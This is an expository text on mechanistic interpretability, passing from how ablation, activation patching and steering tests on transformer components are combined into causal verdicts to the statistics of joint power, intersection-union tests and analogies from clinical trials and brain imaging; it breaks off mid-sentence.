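# Combining ablation, patching and steering tests to decide which model component causes a behaviour

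## Ablation, patching, steering and the rules that turn their results into a verdict

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers make causal claims about parts of a network, for example that a certain attention head copies a name or that a certain direction in the network's internal activity produces refusals. They test such a claim by changing the part's activity while the network runs. They can remove its contribution (ablation), copy its activity from one run into another (activation patching), or push the activity along a chosen direction (steering). Each test yields a number, usually a noisy one, and researchers need a rule for deciding from several such numbers whether the part causes the behaviour.

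### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds to that vector twice. First its attention heads bring in information from other positions, then its MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

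$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The tests are practical because each part adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can overwrite one contribution and let the rest of the model run as usual. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used as a test bed, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so there are 144 heads to test.

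Heads and MLP layers are coarse units. A single neuron is finer, but it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features, which are structures in the space of activations, usually directions, that track one concept and affect its expression. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao reserves "component" for places where computation happens and "feature" for variables that a researcher hypothesises. Barez and colleagues use "component" for both. This section follows the wider usage, so a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can intervene on alone, whether a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a feature or a direction. A circuit is a set of components and connections that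 someone proposes as jointly carrying out a task. Zhao's distinction is still useful for interpreting tests, because the architecture fixes the heads, whereas a feature depends on the procedure that extracted it and may fail a test because that procedure extracted it poorly.

### One prompt and one number

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that does not repeat. To experiment on this one needs a behaviour metric, a number that scores the behaviour. The usual choice starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities:

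$$m = \text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)}.$$

Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The right name's average probability was only 49% because the model assigned the rest to other words.

The choice of metric affects what the tests find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the difference between the logits of the correct and wrong answers, because it is unaffected by a component that raises every name equally and it detects partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. Probabilities distort effect sizes, because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference also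 grows when only the wrong answer's logit falls, so they advise checking the two answers separately.

### Ablation

To test a head in a late layer, for example, the experimenter runs the prompt and records $m$, runs it again with the head's output overwritten, and takes the drop in $m$ as the effect. Variants of this test differ in what replaces the head's output.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over a reference set of prompts, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This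 average keeps what is constant across the set, such as the information that a name belongs in a given position, but removes which name it was and the fact that one name occurs twice. The task depends on that repetition, and averaging over the original sentences would have preserved it because a name always repeats in them.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a single other prompt. The head really produces this value, which matters because a model given activations unlike any it normally computes may fail for reasons unrelated to the head. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Its methods guide lists zero ablation as measuring a "component-removal effect" and reserves the term "necessity" for patching.

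### Activation patching, in two directions

Patching needs two prompts that differ in the fact under study. The clean prompt is the one above, and a corrupted version could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The experimenter runs one prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the other prompt with the saved output in place of the head's own and measures $m$.

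Copying from clean into corrupted (researchers call it denoising) shows whether the head's activity is enough to bring "Mary" back. Zhao normalises the result by the gap between the two runs:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and the patch raises it to −1.4. Then $\rho$ is 0.3, meaning that patching the head closed 30% of the gap. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if the patch overshoots or moves $m$ the wrong way. It can also be misleadingly high. A patch that wrecked the output and left both names equally likely would give $m = 0$ and a score of 0.5. This is an instance of a weakness in the logit difference that Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names largely avoids the problem, because $m$ then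 starts near zero and general damage does little to raise the score.

Copying the head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) shows whether the behaviour breaks without the head's normal activity. Resample ablation is the same operation, so using both on the same prompts repeats one test. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising, which copies from clean into corrupted, are not symmetric, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

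### Steering, at several strengths

Steering adds a vector that the experimenter has built, often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. In the running example, one could average the residual stream at some layer over prompts where the answer is Mary, then subtract the average over prompts where it is John. One would then add $\alpha$ times the difference, $v$, while the model reads a prompt where the answer is John. If $m$ rises as $\alpha$ grows, the direction can induce the behaviour.

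The strength $\alpha$ has no natural unit. Activations vary greatly in size with depth and between model families, so a fixed dose may be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the push as a fraction of the current activation's own length,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and sweeps $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

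A sweep over steering strengths is worth running because the effect of steering often doesn't change linearly with strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports steering on five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, middling strengths made performance worse and high ones moved the model into a different stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, without replacing it with another behaviour at any strength. Testing only one middling strength would have led to the wrong conclusion about tool use. The unit of strength also matters. At a multiplier of 3, the autonomy vector still worked and the deference vector did not, but the deference vector was nearly three times as long, so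 the same multiplier steered the model much harder.

### Necessary and sufficient for what

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour weakens when the experimenter removes it, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when the experimenter restores or induces its activity. Both definitions apply only to the stated intervention and prompts. Zhao includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in the definition of a circuit.

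The choice of ablation matters because each replacement value removes something different. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the fraction of the metric lost under ablation, $1 - m_{\text{ablated}}/m_{\text{normal}}$. If mean ablation of a head lowers the metric from 3.56 to 2.67, the head's necessity is 0.25. Zero ablation of the same head may well give a higher score, but part of that score would come from removing the head's average output, which mean ablation keeps.

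Researchers use "sufficient" to describe the results of two different experiments. In patching, a component is sufficient if restoring its clean activity in an otherwise corrupted run restores the answer. That activity already contains the results of everything earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, although the neuron couldn't have computed it without the head. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, the behaviour must survive when the experimenter replaces everything outside the component or circuit with reference values. A single head will rarely pass this test, because it receives no useful input.

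The choice of corrupted prompt can change a patching result. For example, a head might carry only the position of the right answer ("the first name mentioned") and not the name. With the corrupted prompt used above, the answer moves from the first name to the second, so the head's activity differs between the runs and patching it has an effect. If the corrupted prompt is instead "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer changes to John but is still the first name, so the head's activity is the same in both runs and patching it has no effect. Both results are correct. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such corruptions, each tracing a different property, and note that patching supports no claims about prompts outside the sets used.

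### From an effect to a pass

A drop in $m$ is a quantity that has to be converted into a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose ablating a head lowers $m$ by an average of 0.30 across 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

One criterion is a threshold on effect size. If the threshold is 10% of the normal 3.56, about 0.36, the head fails. Such thresholds are common. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) sets one at 0.10 for steering with function vectors (vectors that represent a task such as forming a plural), and runs patching only on the combinations of task and model that pass it. The choice of threshold is mostly convention, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their own evaluation scheme may lack theoretical grounding. An experimenter can, however, fix the threshold early. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in language models' arithmetic,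 set six predictions per model, with numeric thresholds, before any held-out data existed. The results were still open to dispute, since the paper attributes one model's near-misses to the choice of scoring sites, which was also fixed in advance, and reports that a failed prediction for another model succeeds one layer later.

Another criterion is whether a confidence interval, the range of average effects that are plausible given the data, excludes zero. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.59, so the same head passes. With 50 prompts, the interval would have run from −0.12 to 0.72, and the head would have failed. The criterion guards against chance results but doesn't measure the size of the effect, so even a trivial effect passes with enough prompts.

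Both criteria compare the head's effect with zero, which is often the wrong comparison because almost any interference does some damage. A better comparison is a matched control, which is the same intervention applied to a comparable component, direction or set of labels that should have no specific effect. A drop of 0.30 from ablating the head stands out if ablating each of the other eleven heads in the layer causes a drop of 0.02 to 0.12, but not if several of them also cause a drop of 0.30. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an unusually clear case. In one of its tasks, ablating a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect under study, while matched controls left the effect in place and restoring the connection brought it back.

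For steering, the control is a random direction or location. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports average accuracy of 83.96 when its method chooses which activations to steer in Google's Gemma2-9B-it, and 79.08 when the choice is random. Only the 4.88-point gap is evidence about the chosen activations. Barez and colleagues recommend random components of matched size as controls for both necessity and sufficiency tests. They also add a control that tests the same component on unrelated tasks, where a specific cause should have little effect.

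### Pass rules

An experimenter who runs $k$ pass/fail tests on a component needs a pass rule, the criterion that turns the results into one verdict.

- An all-must-pass rule accepts a component only if all $k$ tests succeed.
- An m-of-k rule accepts it if at least $m$ of them do, for instance two out of three.
- An any-one rule accepts it on a single success.
- A graded score skips the counting and keeps the sizes of the effects, combined across tests or reported side by side.

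For steering, a graded score might be the slope of a line fitted to the effects at several strengths, as in the steerability score that *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses. However, that paper's data don't fit a straight line, and it warns that ratios of such slopes become unreliable once the response nears a ceiling.

People often apply the all-must-pass rule without naming it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient, which is an all-must-pass rule with two tests. The gate in *Steerable but Not Decodable* works similarly, but the tests run in sequence, so a case that fails at the gate never gets a patching result.

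The argument for requiring every test is that each success, taken alone, has an innocent explanation which another test can exclude.

| Test that succeeded | Mistaken reading still open | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The replacement value upset the model in general, and the component does nothing specific | Matched controls; patching with activity from a real run |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | The component carries usable information that the model does not need in ordinary runs | Ablation |
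| Steering | The vector forces the behaviour by a route that the model never takes by itself | Ablation, and patching of the model's own activity |

Zhao similarly argues that evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples. If a component passes all four tests, there are few ways to explain the results without concluding that it causes the behaviour.

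A component that fails any of the tests is harder to judge than one that passes them all. It may play no part in the behaviour. But a test may also have missed a real effect, which becomes more likely with every test added, or another part of the model may have taken over when the experimenter removed the component. All three cases are recorded as "fail", so researchers still need to settle how much they can conclude from a failure when every test can err.

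## How false negatives accumulate when every test must succeed

A causal test can err in either direction. It can succeed on a component that lacks the effect, or fail on a component that has it. The power of a test is the probability that it succeeds when the effect it looks for is real. For a test that compares an average effect with zero, power depends on the true effect $\delta$, its standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts and the number of prompts $n$:

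$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - 1.645\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the cut-off of 1.645 gives a component with no effect a 5% chance of passing. Suppose ablating a head really lowers the logit difference by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example. The test then has a power of 0.23 with 20 prompts, 0.80 with 155, and more than 0.99 with 600.

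### The product rule

Joint power is the probability that all the tests succeed on a component that has every effect tested. If the tests err independently of each other, joint power is the product of the individual powers:

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = \pi_1 \times \pi_2 \times \cdots \times \pi_k.$$

A power of 0.80 is respectable for a single test, but requiring three independent tests with that power to all succeed lowers the joint power to 0.512, and requiring five lowers it to 0.328. With three tests, the rule therefore gives a false negative for almost half of the components that have the full causal role.

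Three independent tests have a joint power of 0.80 if each has a power of $0.80^{1/3}$, or about 0.93. With five tests, each needs a power of about 0.96. For an effect of the size above, raising one test's power from 0.80 to 0.93 increases the number of prompts it needs from 155 to 242. Three tests therefore need about 726 prompts in total, compared with 155 for a single test at 0.80.

Adding prompts reduces false negatives only if passing a test means showing that the effect differs from zero. If passing means exceeding a fixed threshold, such as a drop of 0.36, more prompts make a head with a true drop of 0.30 more likely to fail. Running the tests in sequence, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* does, saves computation but doesn't raise joint power, because a case must still pass every test.

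### A search over 144 heads

Suppose an experimenter tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, of which 3 really cause the behaviour and 141 have nothing to do with it. Each test has a power of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and all the tests are independent. The number of heads that pass, on average, depends on how many tests the rule requires:

| Tests required | Real heads passing (of 3) | Irrelevant heads passing (of 141) | Chance that no real head passes |
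|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 7.05 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.35 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.018 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.00004 | 0.304 |

One test is too few, since about three quarters of the heads that pass it are irrelevant. A second test removes 6.7 irrelevant heads and about half a real one, so it is worth adding. A third removes a further 0.33 of an irrelevant head and 0.38 of a real one, so its value depends on how much worse a false claim is than a missed cause. A fourth and fifth test together remove another 0.55 of a real head but almost no irrelevant ones, because almost none are left.

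With three tests, a head that passes all of them is very likely real, about 99 times in 100, but the list of passing heads is usually incomplete. The model's three real heads all pass in only 13% of searches. In 11.6%, none of them passes and the experimenter gets an empty list, even though every test worked as designed.

The table leaves out heads that have some of the effects and lack others. A head with two real effects but not the third passes with probability $0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.032$, which is 256 times the probability for a head with no effects. If 10 of the 141 heads were of this kind, they would contribute 0.32 false passes on average, against 0.016 from the other 131. So most heads that wrongly pass an all-must-pass rule will have part of the claimed role. More data makes this problem slightly worse, raising the probability from 0.032 towards 0.05, because the two real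 effects become easier to detect while the third test still succeeds by chance 5% of the time.

### When the tests are not independent

The product rule can be wrong in both directions. Imagine ten real heads and three tests, each of which misses two of the ten. If all three tests miss the same two heads, eight heads pass. If each test misses a different pair, only four do. Nothing in the power of the individual tests determines which of these happens. In general,

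$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1-\pi_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i \pi_i,$$

so three tests at 0.80 can have a joint power anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European medicines regulator, gives the lower limit in another form: in the worst case, the probability of a miss is the sum of the separate miss probabilities, here 0.60. For five tests at 0.80 the lower limit is zero.

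Joint power never exceeds the power of the weakest test. For example, three independent tests with powers of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 have a joint power of about 0.45. Perfecting the two strong tests would raise it only to 0.50, so additional prompts should go to the weak one.

Results between the limits depend on how strongly the tests' outcomes correlate. Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007), in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a report by a team of pharmaceutical statisticians and clinicians, calculated joint power for tests with a power of 80% each:

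| Correlation between test statistics | 2 tests | 3 tests | 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 66% |

Even a substantial correlation of 0.5 between the tests recovers only about a third of the power lost by requiring all three to succeed. For one family of trial designs, *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* proves that joint power always rises with the correlation between the outcomes. Researchers planning a study can therefore assume a low correlation as a cautious choice, if a negative one is implausible.

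Tests on a model component could correlate for at least two reasons. If the experimenter uses the same prompts for ablation and patching, a sample in which the head happens to matter little will weaken both results. Heads also differ in strength. Suppose half of them have a power of 0.98 on every test and the other half 0.62. The average power is still 0.80, but the average joint power is 0.59, compared with 0.51 if every head had a power of 0.80, because the failures are concentrated in the weak heads. The joint power for the weak heads is only 0.24, so a researcher who requires every test to succeed would still miss most of them.

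### The intersection-union test

When each test has a controlled false-positive rate, a rule that requires all of them to succeed is called an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data must refute, is that at least one of the effects is absent. This null is a union of three possibilities (no ablation effect, no patching effect or no steering effect), and the rule rejects it only in the intersection of the cases where each test succeeds.

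*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) sets out the general argument for requiring every test to succeed, using the example of a buyer of upholstery fabric. The fabric has to meet nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of abrasion and several grades of colourfastness. The buyer tests each property separately at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

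He proves that the buyer's overall risk of accepting bad fabric is also at most $\alpha$. The proof also applies to attention heads. A head that lacks the patching effect passes the patching test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the other tests as well cannot raise that rate. The argument is the same whichever effect is missing, and it does not assume that the tests are independent.

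This is why each test can stay at level $\alpha$, without the stricter cut-offs that multiple testing usually requires. Those cut-offs are for cases where passing any one test is enough, so each additional test is another chance to succeed by luck. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives figures for a drug with no effect. If each test has a false-positive rate of 2.5% and success on any one of several independent outcomes is enough, the overall rate is about 7% with three outcomes and about 22% with ten. This inflation does not occur when every test must pass, because a single favourable result is not enough.

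The guarantee covers the worst case, which according to Berger occurs when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. In other cases, false positives can be much rarer. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) reports simulations of two tests at the 0.05 level. When the correlation between the outcomes was 0.09, the rule's false positive rate was 0.001 with both effects absent and 0.041 with only one absent. When the correlation was 0.9, the rates were 0.031 and 0.046. Correlation between tests raises joint power, but it also weakens the extra protection against components that have no effect at all.

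Adding a test to an all-must-pass rule reduces power, because every component, including the real causes, becomes less likely to pass. The guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate stays at 0.05, but a pass supports a stronger claim, because it is evidence of one more effect.

A cleverer rule can't recover much of the lost power without behaving oddly. Berger uses a theorem of Lehmann's to show that the all-must-pass rule is the most powerful monotone rule under certain conditions, which independent tests can meet. A rule is monotone if better results on every measurement never turn a pass into a fail. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a test for normally distributed data that has more power than the standard one and the same false-positive guarantee. But where the theorem's conditions hold, any such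 test can't be monotone. An experimenter could then find that a head passed with a weak ablation effect but would have failed with a stronger one, which would be hard to defend in a paper.

### How clinical trials plan for the loss

Drug trials have faced this problem for decades. For some diseases, regulators accept a drug only if it improves all of several outcomes, known as co-primary endpoints. In one approach the FDA describes for migraine drugs, the drug has to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom. Offen and colleagues list many more cases, including Alzheimer's disease with two endpoints and vaccines with ten or more.

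The FDA notes that a trial that must succeed on two independent endpoints, each with 80% power, has an overall power of 64%. It suggests a power of about 90% for each endpoint so that the trial as a whole reaches 80%, and advises careful thought before requiring more than two. The EMEA tells trial designers to account for the higher risk of a false negative when they choose the sample size.

Offen and colleagues worked out how many more patients this takes. Relative to a trial with a single endpoint, a trial with uncorrelated endpoints needs 1.31 times as many patients for two endpoints, 1.49 times for three and 1.96 times for nine, if the effects are equally large. In their worked example, with three endpoints and a correlation of 0.2, a trial that needed 100 patients per group needs 146. (The ratio for the attention head above, 242 to 155, is slightly higher than 1.49 because that test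 used a false-positive rate of 5% and the trials use 2.5%.)

*Power and sample size for clinical trials when efficacy is required in multiple endpoints* (2005) finds that calculating the sample size for each endpoint separately and taking the largest often gives too small a sample, especially when the effects are of similar size. The method works better when one effect is much smaller than the rest, because a sample large enough to detect that effect gives the other tests more power than they need. The equivalent mistake in interpretability would be to choose 155 prompts because that number gives each test alone a power of 0.80.

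Sometimes the extra data does not exist. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient to inform interim design adaptations* notes that the required increase in sample size may be impossible in rare diseases. Prompts are usually easier to obtain than patients, but an experimenter studying a behaviour that appears on only a few dozen known prompts has much the same problem.

Offen and colleagues mainly recommend requiring fewer endpoints. One case they discuss closely resembles the reasoning behind batteries of causal tests. Trials of drugs for an enlarged prostate measure symptoms, but regulators also require an improvement in urinary flow, because symptom scores can improve for the wrong reason. A sleeping pill, for example, would improve the score by making patients get up less often at night. Offen and colleagues accept this concern but argue that, for well-understood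 classes of drug, dedicated studies could settle the question once for all later trials. Similarly, if researchers have shown that a particular ablation does not disrupt the model in general for a class of components, they may not need to test for general disruption each time. How often that condition holds for language models is an empirical question.

If several endpoints must remain, Offen and colleagues propose relaxing the cut-off for each. The usual 2.5% level protects against a case they consider unrealistic, in which the drug has no effect on one endpoint and a very large effect on all the others. For two endpoints, one of their methods averages the false-positive rate over three equally weighted possibilities: the drug affects neither endpoint, has a very large effect on only the first, or has a very large effect on only the second. Keeping the average at 2.5% then allows a level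 of 3.6% per test for two uncorrelated endpoints, and 5.5% for three.

The FDA rejects raising the significance level of each test, arguing that this may undermine the interpretation of each effect. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, object that this leaves the rule much stricter than it looks. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, both tests succeed with probability $0.025^2$, or 0.000625. Running each test at a level of 0.158 would raise the overall false positive rate to the intended 2.5% and give much more power.

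Their arithmetic is right, but only for a drug that affects neither endpoint. A drug with a strong effect on one endpoint and none on the other would be approved almost 16% of the time.

Which side is right about attention heads depends on how common partial causes are. If researchers wanted only to exclude heads unrelated to the behaviour, they could pool all 465 prompts from the three tests into a single test and set its false-positive rate at 0.000125, the combined rate of three independent tests. With the effect size used above, the single test has a power of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the three-test rule. Using several different tests is therefore justified only by the need to exclude heads that have some of the effects but not others, and a relaxed cut-off gives up protection against those heads.

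### Brain imaging: all effects or some effect

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about brain scans. To find areas that respond to both task A and task B, a researcher may compute a statistic for each task at each location. *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (Price, Friston and colleagues, 1999) used a "conjunction" of this kind to find activations common to all subjects in a group, and defined it as the joint refutation of several null hypotheses. SPM, a widely used software package, implemented a conjunction test that takes the smallest statistic at each location and checks whether it is larger than chance would produce.

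In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) showed that the brain-imaging software SPM compared the smallest test statistic with the global null, under which every effect is absent. Rejecting that null shows only that at least one effect is present. To conclude that all of them are, a researcher has to reject the conjunction null, under which at least one is absent. This is also the null hypothesis of the intersection-union test, so every comparison must be significant by itself. Equivalently, the p-value of the conjunction is the largest of the individual p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the effect were absent. Nichols and colleagues surveyed published work and found that researchers very often misread the older test as evidence that every effect was present.

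Three independent tests can together reject the global null, that none of the three effects exists, even when each test gives little evidence for its own effect. If all three p-values are 0.30, the chance that all three would be 0.30 or lower under the global null is $0.30^3$, or 0.027, which is below the 5% threshold.

Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) replied to Nichols and colleagues in the same issue, in *Conjunction revisited*. They accepted that the procedure is valid, but called it very conservative and argued that researchers generally don't need to show that every effect is present. If the comparisons all test for the same treatment, they argued, evidence of at least one effect is enough. If the comparisons differ, and a single uninteresting effect could account for success in $u$ of them, evidence of more than $u$ effects is enough. The SPM software gained a test for this claim,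 which is intermediate between "at least one effect" and "all effects".

The cost of each claim can be worked out for the attention heads, with three independent tests of the size used throughout and an overall false-positive rate of 0.05:

| Claim about the head | Each p-value must be below | A head with all three effects passes | A head with two of the effects passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three effects are present | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
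| At least two are present | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| At least one is present | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Passing a head with only two of the three effects is an error only under the strongest claim, that the head has all three. The danger is that an experimenter will use the threshold for a weaker claim and then report the stronger one, as happened in brain imaging. The experimenter would then have a 36% chance of accepting a head that lacks the third effect, while believing the chance was 5%.

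Friston and colleagues' distinction also applies fairly well here. Requiring success on both noising and resample ablation with the same prompts, for instance, adds nothing. Ablation, patching and steering are more like the comparisons that differ. If general damage to the model could explain success on two of these tests, only evidence of all three effects rules out that explanation. If each alternative explanation could account for success on only one test, evidence of two effects is enough, and a rule that requires all three is stricter than its rationale justifies.

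### Correcting for the number of heads

Friston and colleagues add that the strict procedure is particularly conservative when researchers also correct for searching many locations. The same issue arises in a search over 144 heads, because the 5% guarantee applies to one head at a time. The simplest way to limit the chance of any false pass across the search to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of heads. The conjunction's p-value is the largest of the three, so every test must then reach $0.05/144$, or about 0.00035.

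With 155 prompts per test, this lowers the power of each test from 0.80 to 0.18 and the joint power from 0.51 to 0.006. In 98% of such searches, no real head would pass. Reaching a joint power of 0.80 would take about 590 prompts per test. Even if researchers first used separate data to narrow the search to 10 candidate heads, correcting for those 10 would still reduce the joint power at 155 prompts to 0.10.

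Whether to correct depends again on partial causes. If every head has either all three effects or none, the uncorrected rule keeps the chance of a false pass anywhere in the model below 2%, so a correction would miss real heads while doing little to prevent false passes. But if 10 of the heads have two of the three effects, the chance that at least one of them passes is 28%. Applying the correction without considering which situation is more likely may make a workable search almost certain to find nothing.

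### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

The discussion so far assumes that a component passes a test by rejecting the null hypothesis of no effect. Under this rule, a component tends to fail when there is too little data. The FDA cautions that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not make it true, since the sample may have been too small. A head's failure on 20 prompts is therefore very weak evidence that it has no effect.

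A test can also start from the opposite null hypothesis, that a proposed circuit is ideal, for example that it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. The circuit then passes unless the data contradict this, so too little data leads to a pass. Some published tests of circuits use nulls of this kind.

The same measurements can lead to opposite verdicts under the two conventions. The head in the earlier example failed with 50 prompts because its interval, from −0.12 to 0.72, included zero. The interval also includes the 10% threshold of 0.36, so the head passes if the null hypothesis is that its effect is that large.

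Requiring three tests also works differently when the null favours the circuit. Each test at the 0.05 level wrongly fails an ideal circuit at most 5% of the time, so three tests together do so at most 15% of the time, and 14% if they are independent. This holds for any number of prompts. The risk that grows when data is scarce is that a flawed circuit passes. Suppose the circuit falls short of the ideal by 0.30 on each of three measures, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 as before:

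| Prompts per test | Null is "no effect": a real cause passes all three | Null is "ideal circuit": the flawed circuit passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 155 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| 600 | 0.998 | below 0.001 |

With 20 prompts per test, an experimenter whose null hypothesis is no effect will almost always miss a real cause, and one whose null hypothesis favours the circuit will accept a flawed circuit nearly half the time. Passing all three tests is strong evidence under the first null hypothesis but weak evidence under the second.

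An experimenter can remove the advantage by choosing a different null. The FDA notes that when a drug must have an effect of at least a certain size, the null hypothesis can incorporate that size. For a circuit, the null would be that it falls short of the ideal by 0.30 or more, and the circuit would pass only if the data rejected that null. Weak data would then lead to failure again, and the product rule would apply to good circuits as it does to real causes. With 155 prompts per test and independent errors, even an ideal circuit would pass all three tests only 51% of the time.

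## Why accurate tests can disagree about the same component

A component may help to produce a behaviour but have no ablation effect, because another component performs the same function. The tests can then disagree even though each accurately measures the effect of its own intervention. The calculations of joint power exclude this case because they assume that a real cause has every effect the tests measure, so a test can miss it only when there is too little data.

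A failure is noisy if the intervention changes the behaviour metric enough to pass but the sample did not show it, and structural if the component plays a part in the behaviour but the intervention changes the metric too little to pass on any number of prompts. In the ablation test used above, a head with a true drop of 0.30 is almost certain to pass given enough prompts. If the true drop is zero, the chance of passing stays at 0.05, and more prompts only narrow the confidence interval, to about ±0.03 with 10,000 prompts. The experimenter can then be confident that this ablation does nothing on these prompts, but still doesn't know whether the head is irrelevant or another component compensates when it is ablated.

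### Two toy circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use circuits of three components to explain the two directions of patching. A and B feed C, and only C affects the output. In the OR circuit, C is active if at least one of A and B is active. In the AND circuit, C is active only if both are. All three components are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted run.

Suppose the experimenter copies A's inactive state into the clean run of the OR circuit (noising). B is still active, so C stays active and the behaviour persists. If the experimenter instead copies A's active state into the corrupted run (denoising), C switches on and the behaviour returns. Both results reverse in the AND circuit. Switching A off in the clean run switches C off, and switching A on in the corrupted run leaves C off because B is still off.

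| Circuit | Remove A from the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove or restore C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | No change | Behaviour returns | Full effect |
| AND | Behaviour lost | No change | Full effect |

B gives the same results as A, so a rule that requires success in both directions accepts only C, in either circuit and with any number of prompts. C is where the two signals meet, so the rule leaves out the components that supply them.

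Heimersheim and Nanda expect circuits to contain AND structures, where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures, where components such as backup heads work in parallel. They say that if noising a set of components breaks a behaviour, those components belong to the circuit. They also say that if denoising a set restores the behaviour, the set is a cross-section of the circuit, meaning it carries all the required information at some stage.

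The choice of corrupted prompt can change which pattern appears, even when the circuit is the same. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example above, the neuron needs both "Nobel", which the head supplies, and "Peace", which is already at that position. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, restoring the head doesn't bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. If it replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head does bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still there.

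### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

The toy circuits are all-or-nothing, whereas real components contribute by degrees. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even when contributions simply add up. In this idealised model, the network's internal state on prompt $x$ is

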